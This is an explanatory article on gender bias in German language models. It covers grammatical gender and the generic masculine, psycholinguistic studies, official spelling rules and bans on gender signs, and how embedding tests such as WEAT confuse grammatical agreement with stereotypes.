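# Gender bias and gender-neutral language in German language models: what editing and debiasing can and cannot change

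## German grammatical gender and how language models predict words

A language model is a program that computes how probable each word is at a given place in a text. Chatbots, translation services and autocomplete use such programs. Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to link women and men with different jobs, traits or activities, or to treat one gender as the normal case, when nothing in the text supports doing so. Most research on the subject concerns English. German is a harder case because its grammar marks gender on articles, nouns, adjectives and pronouns. A model needs information about gender to write correct German, but the same information can carry stereotypes. German speakers also disagree about how to refer to people whose gender they do not know, and any model that writes German follows one convention or another.

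### Grammatical gender and the gender of a person

Every German noun has a grammatical gender, which is masculine, feminine or neuter. For objects, it has nothing to do with women and men. In *Genus – Sexus – Gender*, the linguists Diewald and Nübling (2022) give the example of three things to drink from: the mug is masculine ("der Becher"), the cup feminine ("die Tasse") and the glass neuter ("das Glas"). German requires agreement, meaning that articles, adjectives and pronouns must match their noun in gender and number. Articles and adjectives must also match it in case, which shows, for example, whether the noun is the subject or object of the verb.

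The singular forms of "the" show how tangled the matching is. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, chose them for a study of how models store grammar, because gender and case together fix a small, closed set:

| | Nominative (subject) | Accusative (direct object) | Dative (indirect object) | Genitive (possession) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
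| Feminine | die | die | der | der |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |

The German definite article has six forms for the twelve singular combinations of gender and case, and only "den" belongs to a single combination. "Der" is the masculine nominative ("der Arzt kommt", the doctor is coming), the feminine dative ("ich danke der Ärztin", I thank the female doctor) and the feminine genitive ("die Praxis der Ärztin", the female doctor's practice). Nobody can therefore infer a person's gender from "der" without also working out the case. The plural article does not mark gender, so "die" goes with both the masculine "Ärzte" and the feminine "Ärztinnen".

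Grammatical gender follows personal gender more closely in nouns for people. Nearly all nouns whose meaning includes "female" are feminine, and nearly all whose meaning includes "male" are masculine, as with "die Tante" (aunt) and "der Onkel" (uncle). Diewald and Nübling are partisans in the debate over whether the two kinds of gender are related, and they argue that they are. They attribute even the best-known exception, the neuter "das Mädchen" (girl), to social ideas about women who are not yet grown up or married. The correlation does not depend on that explanation, and it is what matters for a program that learns from the statistics of text.

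Some German nouns can refer to a person of any gender, whatever their grammatical gender. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*, list one of each grammatical gender: "die Person" (person, feminine), "der Mensch" (human being, masculine) and "das Kind" (child, neuter). A man is also "die Person", and the pronoun that refers back to that noun is "sie", the same word as "she". Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used such nouns to write prompts that leave gender open, such as a request to describe "eine fiktive Person, die auf einer Baustelle arbeitet" (a fictional person who works on a building site). The words "eine", "fiktive" and "die" are feminine to agree with "Person" and do not imply that the worker is a woman.

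With some nouns, only the article shows the person's gender. "Vorsitzende" (chairperson), which comes from a participle, has the same form in "der Vorsitzende" (a man) and "die Vorsitzende" (a woman). A noun's grammatical gender can also lead writers to use feminine forms when no woman is involved, as in "die Kirche ist Arbeitgeberin" (the church is an employer), where "Kirche" is feminine. *Ist sie Anfänger oder Anfängerin?*, a linguistic study of nouns that describe the subject of a sentence, reports that these nouns take the feminine ending "-in" almost 100 percent of the time when the subject is both female and grammatically feminine. The rate is lower after "Mädchen" (girl), which is grammatically neuter.

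### The generic masculine and its alternatives

Many German nouns for people come in pairs, such as "Arzt" and "Ärztin". The masculine form can refer to men or, as the generic masculine, to people of any or unknown gender. The word itself does not show which the writer intends. Diewald and Nübling illustrate this with "In den Kitas fehlen Erzieher" (nurseries are short of educators). "Erzieher" covers everyone if the writer goes on to complain that too few qualified people apply, but it means men if the writer goes on to note that men make up only about 2 percent of the profession. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues had human annotators settle such cases one by one. It is a separate question whether readers take the generic masculine as neutral, which researchers dispute and have tested in experiments.

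Gender-inclusive language is the umbrella term for wordings that avoid the generic masculine. Here is one sentence, "The doctor says that he or she is coming tomorrow", in the main forms:

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Masculine | Der Arzt sagt, dass er morgen kommt. |
| Pair form | Der Arzt oder die Ärztin sagt, dass er oder sie morgen kommt. |
| Neutral noun | Die ärztliche Fachperson sagt, dass sie morgen kommt. |
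| Gender star | Der\*die Ärzt\*in sagt, dass er\*sie morgen kommt. |
| Neopronoun system | De Arzte sagt, dass en morgen kommt. |

The pair form names only women and men, so *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (2023) classes it as binary, along with the slash form ("Lehrer/innen", teachers). Writers put a gender star, colon ("Lehrer:innen") or underscore ("Lehrer\_innen") between the stem and the feminine ending to include people who are neither women nor men. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues point out that these signs work best in the plural, where articles and adjectives are the same for both genders and the ending "-innen" separates cleanly from the stem. In the singular, the writer also has to give both forms of the article and the pronoun. "Arzt" is awkward too because its vowel changes in "Ärztin", so no single stem fits both forms.

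A gender-neutral form does not mark a person's gender. One example is "Ärztliche Fachperson" (medical professional), from *The Lou Dataset* (2024), a collection of German texts in several such wordings. The "sie" in that row of the table agrees with the feminine noun "Fachperson" and does not indicate the doctor's gender. Plural participles such as "die Studierenden" (students) are also neutral, but in the singular the article marks gender.

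The last row shows the most radical system, De-e, which grew out of a community effort and adds a fourth grammatical gender to German, with its own articles, noun endings and pronouns. A neopronoun is a newly proposed pronoun without masculine or feminine gender, such as "en" or "xier". Both change with case, as the old pronouns do. "En" becomes "em" in the dative, and "xier" becomes "xien" in the accusative and "xiem" in the dative. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) note that speakers have not agreed on which neopronoun belongs with which new noun form, so *GRUFF*, their test of how models handle German pronouns, accepts either one after any gender-neutral noun.

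The labels vary between authors. *The Lou Dataset* and *Building Bridges* (2024), a study of machine translation into German, use "gender-fair" as the umbrella term and reserve "inclusive" for the star and similar signs. *Building Bridges* also describes a rarer approach in which an "x" replaces the gendered endings, so that "the reader" becomes "dix Lesx". The study tests only neutral rewording and the star-type signs, which it selected as the most common approaches in general use.

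### Tokens, weights and representations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other positions in the text and computes a new vector, called a representation, for every position. The numbers that determine how each layer computes are the weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the words that occur in the training text get higher probabilities. The models in *GRUFF* range from about 110 million to 70 billion weights.

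At the end the model turns the last representation into a score s for every token in the list, and the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "sie" and "er" are the only possible tokens and "sie" scores three points higher, "sie" gets a probability of about 95 percent. If their scores are equal, each gets 50 percent.

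A model receives no direct information about the letters and sounds inside a token, so anything it has learned about them must be encoded in the vectors. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this encoding for the English choice between "a" and "an". For three small models (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families), they fitted a linear classifier, a weighted sum with a cut-off, to separate the vectors of words that begin with a vowel sound from those of other words. They fitted it only on words where spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on words where the two conflict, such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma.

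The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of vectors. When Kim and Lee subtracted that direction from every token, a newly fitted classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the information lay along one line. They then built artificial tokens that differed only in their position on that line and placed them in a sentence for the model to translate. Moving the token along the line shifted the model's preference from "a" to "an". This experiment concerned an English sound, not German gender, but methods that try to remove gender from a model follow the same basic steps of finding a direction, removing it and seeing what changes.

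### Choosing the article before the noun

Language models come in two main types. Gap-filling models, which researchers call encoder-only, predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. Next-word models, which researchers call decoder-only and which include chatbots, predict each token only from the text before it and generate text one token at a time.

Gap-filling models have a large advantage over next-word models in predicting German articles, because the noun that determines the article comes after it. In "\_\_\_ Ergebnis bestätigt die Hypothese" (the result confirms the hypothesis), an example from Drechsel and colleagues, a gap-filling model can use the noun "Ergebnis". It is neuter and the subject of the sentence, so the missing word is "das". A next-word model has to predict the article without the noun. To include two next-word models in their study, Drechsel and colleagues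 had to add a small classifier that uses the model's representations at the three or five positions after the gap. Even then, it predicted the six articles only moderately well.

Next-word models still write German articles correctly most of the time. When a model writes its own text, it chooses the noun as well as the article, so it can pick a noun that fits the article it has just written. The result is better if the model already has information about the likely noun when it picks the article. Kim and Lee found such information for English. When a model chooses between "a" and "an", its representation already contains a forecast of the following word, and the sound of that word influences the choice.

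*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights choose an article to fit a noun they have not yet written. The models continued openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". The 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. Its internal features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made the correct "an" less likely. The two smallest models wrote the more common "a" every time.

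The Spanish version of the experiment is closer to German, since "el" and "la" depend on the noun's grammatical gender. Its results were much weaker. No model correctly predicted the feminine "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at languages other than English and Chinese. The evidence that models anticipate the noun is therefore solid for an English sound rule but thin for gendered articles, and neither study tested German. It is reasonable to infer from a German model's correct output that it carries some information about the noun in advance, but how it does so remains open.

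Word order matters for bias because a German article limits which nouns can follow it. Once a model has written "Die", the next noun can be "Ärztin" or the plural "Ärzte", but not "Arzt". Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) used this in *Dual Debiasing* by having a model translate English sentences of the form "The X is there" into German, where X is a profession. The first German word is an article, so with a profession such as "doctor", the choice between "Der" and "Die" gives the person a gender before the profession is named.

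### One sentence, four questions

The opening "Die Ärztin sagte, dass ..." (the female doctor said that ...) raises four separate questions.

Agreement means that the forms of words fit together. Checking whether an article agrees with its noun requires knowing the noun's gender and case. "Ärztin" is feminine, so its definite article is "die" when it is the subject. "Der Ärztin" is correct when the noun is in the dative, as in "Der Ärztin sagte niemand etwas" (nobody told the doctor anything).

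Factual gender is the gender of a person as given in the text. The ending "-in" shows that this doctor is a woman, so a pronoun that refers to her should be "sie". "Er" could still follow if it referred to somebody else, such as a male patient. Mewes and colleagues rule out that reading by writing test sentences in which the pronoun can refer only to the person already named, as in "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass \_\_\_ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that \_\_\_ does not work at weekends). A model that prefers "er" there has misgendered the vet. A model that prefers "sie" is right, but it is hard to tell whether it followed agreement or factual gender, since both require "sie". In other sentences the two differ. After "die Person", agreement requires "sie" even though the text gives no gender. After "das Mädchen", strict agreement gives "es" (it), while the meaning of the word favours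 "sie".

A stereotype is an association between a gender and a job, trait or activity that the text does not state. In this sentence, it can appear in the words after the pronoun. For example, a model might give "had to collect the children" a higher probability after "Die Ärztin sagte, dass sie" than after "Der Arzt sagte, dass er". Both sentences are grammatical and match the doctor's stated gender, so a grammar test would not detect the stereotype.

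Writers have to choose a form when they do not know who the doctor is. "Der Arzt sagte, dass er ..." then has correct agreement and contradicts no stated fact. Someone who objects to it is objecting to the generic masculine and would prefer another form from the table above. When a model translates the English "the doctor" as "der Arzt", it may be repeating a stereotype about doctors or following a writing convention, and the wording is the same in both cases. Gnadt and colleagues list this ambiguity of masculine job titles among the particular difficulties of measuring gender bias in German.

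### What a model loses without gender information

If a method removed everything about gender from the representations behind "Die Ärztin sagte, dass \_\_\_", the scores for "er" and "sie" could no longer depend on who the doctor is. Any remaining difference would come from elsewhere, such as how common each word is in general. The smallest Qwen models may give an idea of the result. They showed hardly any sign of the upcoming noun and chose the more common article every time. Such a method would certainly weaken stereotypes, but the model would also call a female doctor "er".

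Limisiewicz and colleagues state the aim more narrowly, using two English sentence openings. The probabilities of "he", "she" and "them" should be balanced after "The salesperson laughed because", since the text doesn't indicate the salesperson's gender. "He" should stay highly probable after "The king laughed because". A useful method has to change the first prediction without changing the second.

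That would be easy if a model kept stereotypes and factual gender in different places. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested this on two English models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found the 50 neurons (single numbers inside a layer) that contributed most to gender predictions based on stereotypes and set them to zero. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7 to 47.0 percent. On prompts where the text stated the gender, the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91.5 to 79.9 percent. This second drop was smaller than the intended one, but a test that measured only stereotypes would have missed it and counted the edit as a success.

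Veloso and Schütze leave open whether the same entanglement exists in languages with grammatical gender. If it does, more could go wrong in German, because a model has to get gender right in more words. "A new doctor said that she was coming" marks the doctor's gender only in the pronoun, while "Eine neue Ärztin sagte, dass sie komme" marks it in the article, the adjective, the noun and the pronoun.

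## What counts as fair and what counts as correct in German

People judge a model's German by whether it is fair to the people it describes and whether it is correct, but both standards are disputed. Linguists disagree about how far the generic masculine leaves women out, and the best-known alternative, the gender star, is not part of the official spelling rules. A developer who wants a fairer model has to decide what fair means, and the model may then write sentences that a school or a ministry would reject.

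### How readers understand the generic masculine

Gygax and colleagues (2008) compared readers of English, French and German. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as "Die Spione kamen aus dem Besprechungsraum" (the spies came out of the meeting room), then judged whether a second sentence mentioning women or men in the group was a sensible continuation. In English, where "spies" has no grammatical gender, readers' answers followed stereotypes about the occupation. In French and German, readers favoured continuations with men whatever the stereotype.

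Irmen (2007) found a similar contrast within German by tracking eye movements. Bröder and Rosar (2025), in *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, summarise her two experiments. In the first, readers saw a general statement with a masculine plural such as "Mieter" (tenants), followed by a sentence about "diese Männer" (these men) or "diese Frauen" (these women). They processed "diese Männer" much faster. A male stereotype widened the gap, while neutral and female stereotypes had no significant effect. The second experiment used plurals that do not mark gender, such as "Alleinerziehende" (single parents). Readers were faster with "diese Frauen" after stereotypically female nouns and with "diese Männer" after stereotypically male ones. The masculine form therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the stereotype.

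Bröder and Rosar ran their own experiment online in 2022, using only general statements. One item begins "Ein Jogger sollte immer bequeme Schuhe tragen" (a jogger should always wear comfortable shoes), then mentions two joggers, one with sore toes and one with good shoes. Participants filled in a first name for each, so they could name both a woman and a man instead of having to choose one gender. Bröder and Rosar told participants that the study was about trends in naming and mixed in sentences about animals. They excluded seven people who guessed the real purpose, which left 53, including 27 men and 24 women.

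Of the 1,243 names given for the twelve main nouns, 61.7 percent were male. All the names for "Fußballspieler" (footballer) were male, as were 87.5 percent of those for "Programmierer" (programmer). The names for "Jogger" were almost evenly split, at 50.5 percent male, and "Katzenbesitzer" (cat owner) got more female names than male ones. The male share was 82.4 percent for stereotypically male nouns, 59.2 percent for neutral ones and 43.4 percent for stereotypically female ones.

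In a regression, stereotype was the strongest predictor of a female name. The odds of a female name were also 1.9 times as high for roles such as jogger as for occupations, 1.5 times as high in the second blank as in the first, and 1.4 times as high when the participant was a woman. Singular or plural made no significant difference in this analysis, although the paper's abstract lists plural forms among the conditions that bring women to mind. Bröder and Rosar did not test pair forms or stars, so their figures do not show how many more female names another wording would have produced.

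Their pilot study shows how much the rest of the sentence matters. Raters in earlier research had judged "Zuschauer" (spectators) to be evenly split between women and men. But in a sentence about spectators making noise in the cinema, 77.1 percent of the names were male, probably because people associate disruptive behaviour with men.

### The case against a strong male reading

The linguist Gisela Zifonun objects that experiments have often tested sentences about particular people, such as the spies who leave a meeting room, whom a reader may well picture. In her view, a typical generic masculine refers to nobody in particular, as in "Die Situation von Ausländern in Deutschland ist sehr schwierig" (the situation of foreigners in Germany is very difficult). Bröder and Rosar are not defending the generic masculine, but they share much of this criticism. They say that most studies have tested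 references to particular people, for which a male reading is to be expected.

An article in Worldcrunch, translated from German, raises further doubts. It argues that nobody pictures 60.5 million men when a newspaper reports that 60.5 million "Bürger" (citizens) are entitled to vote. It cites a 2012 study in which German speakers took 97 percent of masculine plurals as gender-neutral. It also argues that the cause must lie in society, because speakers of Turkish, Hungarian and Japanese associate pilots and soldiers with men too, although their languages have no grammatical gender. It adds that many experiments tested small groups of students, most of them women, and that the effects can be small. When asked to name twelve celebrities, participants named an average of 2.4 women if the question used the generic masculine and 2.7 if it used the pair form.

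The 2012 study appears to be one by De Backer and De Cuypere, whose results Bröder and Rosar report in more detail. The plural figure is right, but in the singular the same participants took 83.2 percent of the masculine nouns, and 92.2 percent of those for occupations, as male. The questions were multiple choice, with "male and/or female" as one of the options. The answers therefore show which readings people accept when asked, but not who comes to mind first, which reading times and name-giving tasks try to capture.

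The celebrity experiment had a third condition, a short form with the ending "-innen", and there the average rose to 4.7 women. That is nearly double the figure for the generic masculine, though the article calls it modest. The German participants in the experiment by Gygax and colleagues were all women. Women name women more often than men do, so an all-female sample would be more likely to understate a male reading than to exaggerate it.

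The comparison with Turkish shows that stereotypes alone can produce a male association, but Irmen's experiments and the contrast between English and German suggest that grammar contributes too. Schmitz, Schneider and Esser (2022) complain in *An exploration of the underlying semantic features of masculine generics in German* that almost no earlier study had included stereotypes in its analysis. That seems too harsh, because Bröder and Rosar cite a dozen studies that found stereotype effects.

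Zifonun's objection is the hardest to dismiss. Körner and colleagues (2022) responded by testing phrases with words such as "alle" (all) and still found a male bias. Irmen also found a male bias in experiments with general statements. So did Bröder and Rosar, but theirs nearly vanished for some nouns. The evidence fits a male reading that is strong when a noun refers to a single person or to a job associated with men, and weak for plurals such as "citizens" in general statements.

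### How newspapers use masculine nouns

Both sides make claims about how writers typically use the generic masculine. To check them, Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, took 21 common nouns for people from German press texts published between 2006 and 2020. Two annotators read the texts and decided for each masculine form whether it referred to men or to people of any gender. The analysis covers the 6,195 occurrences on which they agreed, including feminine forms. These are some of the results:

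| Noun | Masculine forms, as a share of all occurrences | Generic uses, as a share of masculine forms |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger (citizen) | 94% | 99% |
| Teilnehmer (participant) | 89% | 95% |
| Mitarbeiter (employee) | 87% | 90% |
| Lehrer (teacher) | 73% | 80% |
| Spieler (player) | 92% | 62% |
| Chef (boss) | 80% | 41% |
| Minister (minister) | 58% | 30% |
| Präsident (president) | 87% | 3% |
| Leiter (head, manager) | 71% | 1% |

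"Mitarbeiter" and "Präsident" appear in the masculine equally often, but "Mitarbeiter" almost always covers everyone, while "Präsident" almost always means a man. "Bürger", the noun in the sentence about voters, has the highest generic share of all 21 nouns, which makes it the strongest example for defenders of the generic masculine but a poor guide to other nouns. Across nouns for prestigious positions, 58 percent of all occurrences referred to a specific man. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues leave open whether this only reflects who holds such positions or whether the press also prefers to write about men.

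The study supports Zifonun on one point. Generic masculines occurred mainly in the plural and in indefinite phrases such as "teachers" or "all teachers", so experiments with "the spies" test a less common use. The study did not support another linguist's claim that writers mainly use them for statements about a whole class of people. In such texts, "Präsident" rarely refers to anyone but a man, so a language model trained on them may learn a male association for that noun that it does not learn for "Bürger", though the study did not test any models.

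Rewriting press texts in inclusive language would change an average of 0.95 percent of all words, and 9.99 percent of the words that refer to people. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues counted these changes in their earlier study of 261 texts with about 93,500 words in total. More than a third of the texts would not change at all. These counts bear on another criticism of inclusive language, that it makes texts long and hard to read. Nouns made up 90 percent of the affected words, because the surrounding words often stay the same. In "die traditionell schwachen bayerischen Genossen" (the traditionally weak Bavarian comrades), only the last word changes, to "Genoss\*innen" or "Genossinnen und Genossen".

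The figure of 0.95 percent is probably a little low, since it leaves out words on which the two annotators disagreed. It also excludes words that a writer adds, as when a pair form turns one word into three. Job advertisements and letters to staff would probably need more changes than news reports, many of which are about named individuals. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues cite German experiments in which inclusive wording did not make texts harder to understand.

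### What the official spelling rules say

The Council for German Orthography is responsible for German spelling. It is supported by Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, South Tyrol and the German-speaking Community of Belgium. Its proposals become binding only when state authorities adopt them, and the rules then apply to schools and public administration, including the courts. Companies, newspapers and private writers can spell as they like.

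In July 2023 the Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung (the Council) decided not to recommend adding the star, underscore, colon or similar signs inside words to the official rules, and it upheld that decision in December (*Pressemitteilung vom 15.12.2023*, 2023). The Council believes that gender-fair language should address everyone, but considers this a task for society that spelling rules cannot solve. It wants gender-fair texts to be factually correct, easy to understand, suitable for reading aloud, legally unambiguous and, where possible, easy to translate automatically. They also should not make written German harder to learn. The decision does not affect pair forms and neutral nouns, which contain no special signs.

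Whether a gender star is a spelling mistake is less clear. In *Was der Rechtschreibrat beschlossen hat*, Lobin (2023), a member of the Council, writes that it voted unanimously to class gender signs as special characters, a group that also includes § and %. He recalls that some media reported this as a continuing ban and others as a partial recognition. Scholars of German at the Universität Gießen argue that nothing in the rules or in the new passage justifies marking such forms as errors. The Council leaves marking in schools to the education authorities and notes that universities' right to depart from the official spelling is disputed.

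### What authorities allow and forbid

A survey by the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reported in *Ministerien handhaben Gendersprache sehr unterschiedlich* (2026) on 3 December 2026, found that German ministries vary widely in their use of gender-neutral language and that only the Foreign Office has a strictly monitored ban. An English headline, *Germany bans gender-neutral language in foreign ministry* (2026), makes the ban sound broader than it is. According to *Grünen-Politikerin kritisiert Wadephuls Gender-Verbot* (2026), it concerns special characters. A ban of that kind still allows "Studierende" (students) and "Lehrkraft" (teacher).

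The German states set their own rules for schools and universities. In Hesse, the parties negotiating a coalition announced in November 2023 that they would stop the use of special characters in schools, universities and broadcasting. Bavaria has banned these characters in state offices, schools and universities since April 2024. In June 2026 the Freie Wähler party blocked a further rule in Bavaria's university law (ntv, *Freie Wähler verhindern Gender-Regelung in Hochschulgesetz*, 2026). The lawyer Ulrike Lembke argues that such bans violate the constitution when they apply to universities, in a legal opinion of March 2026 titled *Verfassungswidrige Anweisung zur Diskriminierung* ("Unconstitutional instruction to discriminate"). At the local level, the mayor of Cottbus moved in July 2026 to stop a city council resolution on language rules (ntv, *Cottbuser OB will Beschluss zu Gender-Sprachregeln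 stoppen*, 2026).

The Austrian education ministry's guide to the updated spelling rules, *Anpassungen im Regelwerk der deutschen Rechtschreibung*, covers special characters in an appendix. In 2021, the Swiss Federal Chancellery told federal offices not to use the star or similar signs in German texts. Many other public bodies and large companies encourage inclusive wording in their guidelines. The form "Lehrer\*innen" therefore fits one user's house style but breaks another's rules, so someone has to tell the model which rules apply.

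### Where inclusive forms strain the grammar

The star works best in the plural, but case endings cause trouble even there, as the dative row of this table shows:

| | Masculine | Feminine | Star form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative singular (a new teacher) | ein neuer Lehrer | eine neue Lehrerin | ein\*e neue\*r Lehrer\*in |
| Accusative singular | einen neuen Lehrer | eine neue Lehrerin | eine\*n neue\*n Lehrer\*in |
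| Genitive singular | eines neuen Lehrers | einer neuen Lehrerin | eines\*einer neuen Lehrer\*in |
| Dative plural (the new teachers) | den neuen Lehrern | den neuen Lehrerinnen | den neuen Lehrer\*innen |
| Nominative plural (the new doctors) | die neuen Ärzte | die neuen Ärztinnen | die neuen Ärzt\*innen |

In the singular, the writer has to work out for each word whether its masculine and feminine forms differ. The adjective needs a star in "ein\*e neue\*r Lehrer\*in" but not in "der\*die neue Lehrer\*in", because after the definite article "neue" fits both genders. The order of the forms also varies. "Ein\*e" starts with the masculine form and adds the feminine ending, while "eine\*n" does the reverse.

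The masculine noun also loses its case endings in the star form. "Den Lehrern" ends in "-n" to mark the dative plural, but in "den Lehrer\*innen" the part before the star is "Lehrer", which would be wrong as a dative plural on its own. The genitive "-s" of "Lehrers" disappears in the same way. One can defend the star form as a single word that follows the feminine pattern, but then it is no longer a simple abbreviation of the two older forms.

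With nouns such as "Arzt" (doctor), whose vowel changes in the feminine "Ärztin", the part before the star is not a word. Muellenmeister's *Irgendwas Neutrales* gives a magazine example that combines several of these problems. The magazine welcomes "unsere\*n, neue\*n Kolleg\*in" (our new colleague) and continues with "der\*die" (who). The masculine form would be "unseren neuen Kollegen", so the starred article and adjective include the masculine accusative ending, but the noun does not.

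The sign also causes difficulty when a text is read aloud. Screen readers, which speak text for blind and partially sighted people, may pronounce the sign, pause at it or skip it, depending on the program and its settings. If the sign is skipped, "Lehrer\*innen" sounds like "Lehrerinnen", and listeners hear a sentence about women only. Human speakers usually pause briefly before "innen" to prevent this. The Council explicitly mentions blind and partially sighted people in its demand for texts that work when read aloud.

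### Three goals that can conflict

Supporters of inclusive language have at least three goals. The first is to treat women and men equally, so that a text presents neither as the normal case. The second is visibility, meaning that readers can see that women are among the people described. The third is to include people who are neither women nor men. This goal has had legal weight in Germany since 2017, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution protects these people from discrimination because of their gender. Krome (2022), in *Gendern in der Schule*, puts their number at about 160,000, based on the ruling.

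The sentence "Die Lehrerinnen und Lehrer streiken" (the female and male teachers are on strike) meets the first two goals but not the third, because a pair form names only women and men. "Die Lehrkräfte streiken" (the teaching staff are on strike) leaves nobody out, but it gives no sign that any of the strikers are women. Readers may still think of men when a neutral noun refers to a profession that people associate with men, as they did in Irmen's second experiment after reading the neutral plural "Vorstandsvorsitzende" (board chairs).

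"Die Lehrer\*innen streiken" is an attempt to meet all three goals, and Müller-Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment which suggests that readers take such signs to cover all genders. But the form is outside the official rules, and a screen reader may read it as a feminine plural. Non-binary people do not agree on a single solution either. The magazine that welcomed its "Kolleg\*in" also printed an article in the same issue that used the neopronoun "dey", adapted from the English "they".

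The choice of goal also affects how a model scores. Replacing "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" with "Lehrkräfte" lowers the score on a test that counts how often a model mentions women, but makes no difference on a test that counts generic masculines.

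## Measuring gender associations in embeddings and word probabilities

Counting feminine or masculine forms requires text written by the model. Other tests only compare the model's vectors for different words or the probabilities it gives them. Researchers designed most of these tests for English. In German, the same calculations often measure grammatical agreement instead of stereotypes.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

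The best-known test compares static word embeddings. A static embedding represents each word as one fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

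Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as words for careers and words for family life. It also takes two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as "male, boy, father" and "female, girl, mother". The association of one target word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

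A positive value means that w lies closer to the male words. The test statistic is the sum of these values for X minus the sum for Y. The effect size puts the difference on a common scale:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

If X and Y contain the same number of words, d cannot exceed 2. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, researchers reshuffle the target words between X and Y many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a difference at least as large as the original one.

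Here is the calculation for four German words, with invented numbers:

| Target word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büro (office) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gehalt (salary) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Familie (family) | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| Hochzeit (wedding) | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 |

The test statistic is 0.12 − (−0.12) = 0.24. The two sets average 0.06 and −0.06, and the standard deviation is about 0.072, so d is 0.12 / 0.072, or about 1.7. In English, this result would suggest a strong link between men and careers. In German, it might reflect only grammatical gender, because "Familie" and "Hochzeit" are feminine nouns while "Büro" and "Gehalt" are neuter.

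### Why "Lehrer" is close to "er"

German masculine nouns, including those for objects such as "der Löffel" (the spoon), appear with the same articles, adjective endings and pronouns ("er") as "Mann" (man) and "Vater" (father), which pulls their vectors towards those words. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) examined German and Italian embeddings and found that nouns of the same grammatical gender lie closer together, which they attribute to agreement. Onnis and Lim also compared nouns for objects in 26 languages with grammatical gender and found them closer to "male" or "female" in line with their grammatical gender.

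The same effect applies to masculine job titles. "Erzieher" (nursery teacher) often appears near "der" and "er" even though few men do the job. Lists of masculine titles will therefore tend to look male-biased, and lists of feminine titles female-biased, regardless of stereotypes about the jobs.

McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, measured how large the effect is. They trained embeddings on translated film and television subtitles in German, Spanish, English and Dutch, with 2.6 to 2.9 million words per language. They used English and Dutch for comparison because neither divides its nouns into masculine and feminine as German and Spanish do. They ran one WEAT with career and family words and another, for German and Spanish, with masculine and feminine nouns for objects, such as "Mond" (moon, masculine)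 and "Sonne" (sun, feminine).

| Language | Career and family words: effect size (p-value) | Masculine and feminine nouns: effect size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6 (below 0.01) | – |
| Dutch | 1.0 (0.03) | – |
| German | 0.85 (0.08) | 1.9 (below 0.01) |
| Spanish | 1.0 (above 0.3) | 1.9 (below 0.001) |

The German grammar effect is close to the maximum of 2, while the career effect is not statistically significant. When McCurdy and Serbetçi compared only feminine career words with feminine family words, the career effect rose to 1.1 and became significant. With only masculine words, it disappeared. The non-significant result therefore doesn't show that German subtitles lack the career stereotype. The test is a poor measure of stereotypes because its result depends on the grammatical gender of the words the researcher chooses.

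McCurdy and Serbetçi also tried removing the grammar before training. They reduced every word in the subtitles to its dictionary form, so that articles and adjectives lost their gendered endings. The grammar effect almost disappeared, with the German test statistic falling from 2.62 to below 0.2. The link between men and careers also shrank in both German and English. The smaller link is hard to interpret because in English the procedure also changed "she" to "he", which removed factual gender and much of the evidence from which a program could learn a stereotype. The method is useful for finding where an association comes from, but a model trained on such text could not write German.

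### Scoring a gap in a sentence

Modern language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, and WEAT does not carry over well. Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes*, recount that an adaptation of WEAT to whole sentences gave inconclusive results. In 2019 Kurita and colleagues proposed using a gap-filling model's own predictions instead. Their log-probability score compares how probable a word for a person is when the job is visible and when it is hidden:

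score = ln( P(person word, job visible) / P(person word, job hidden) )

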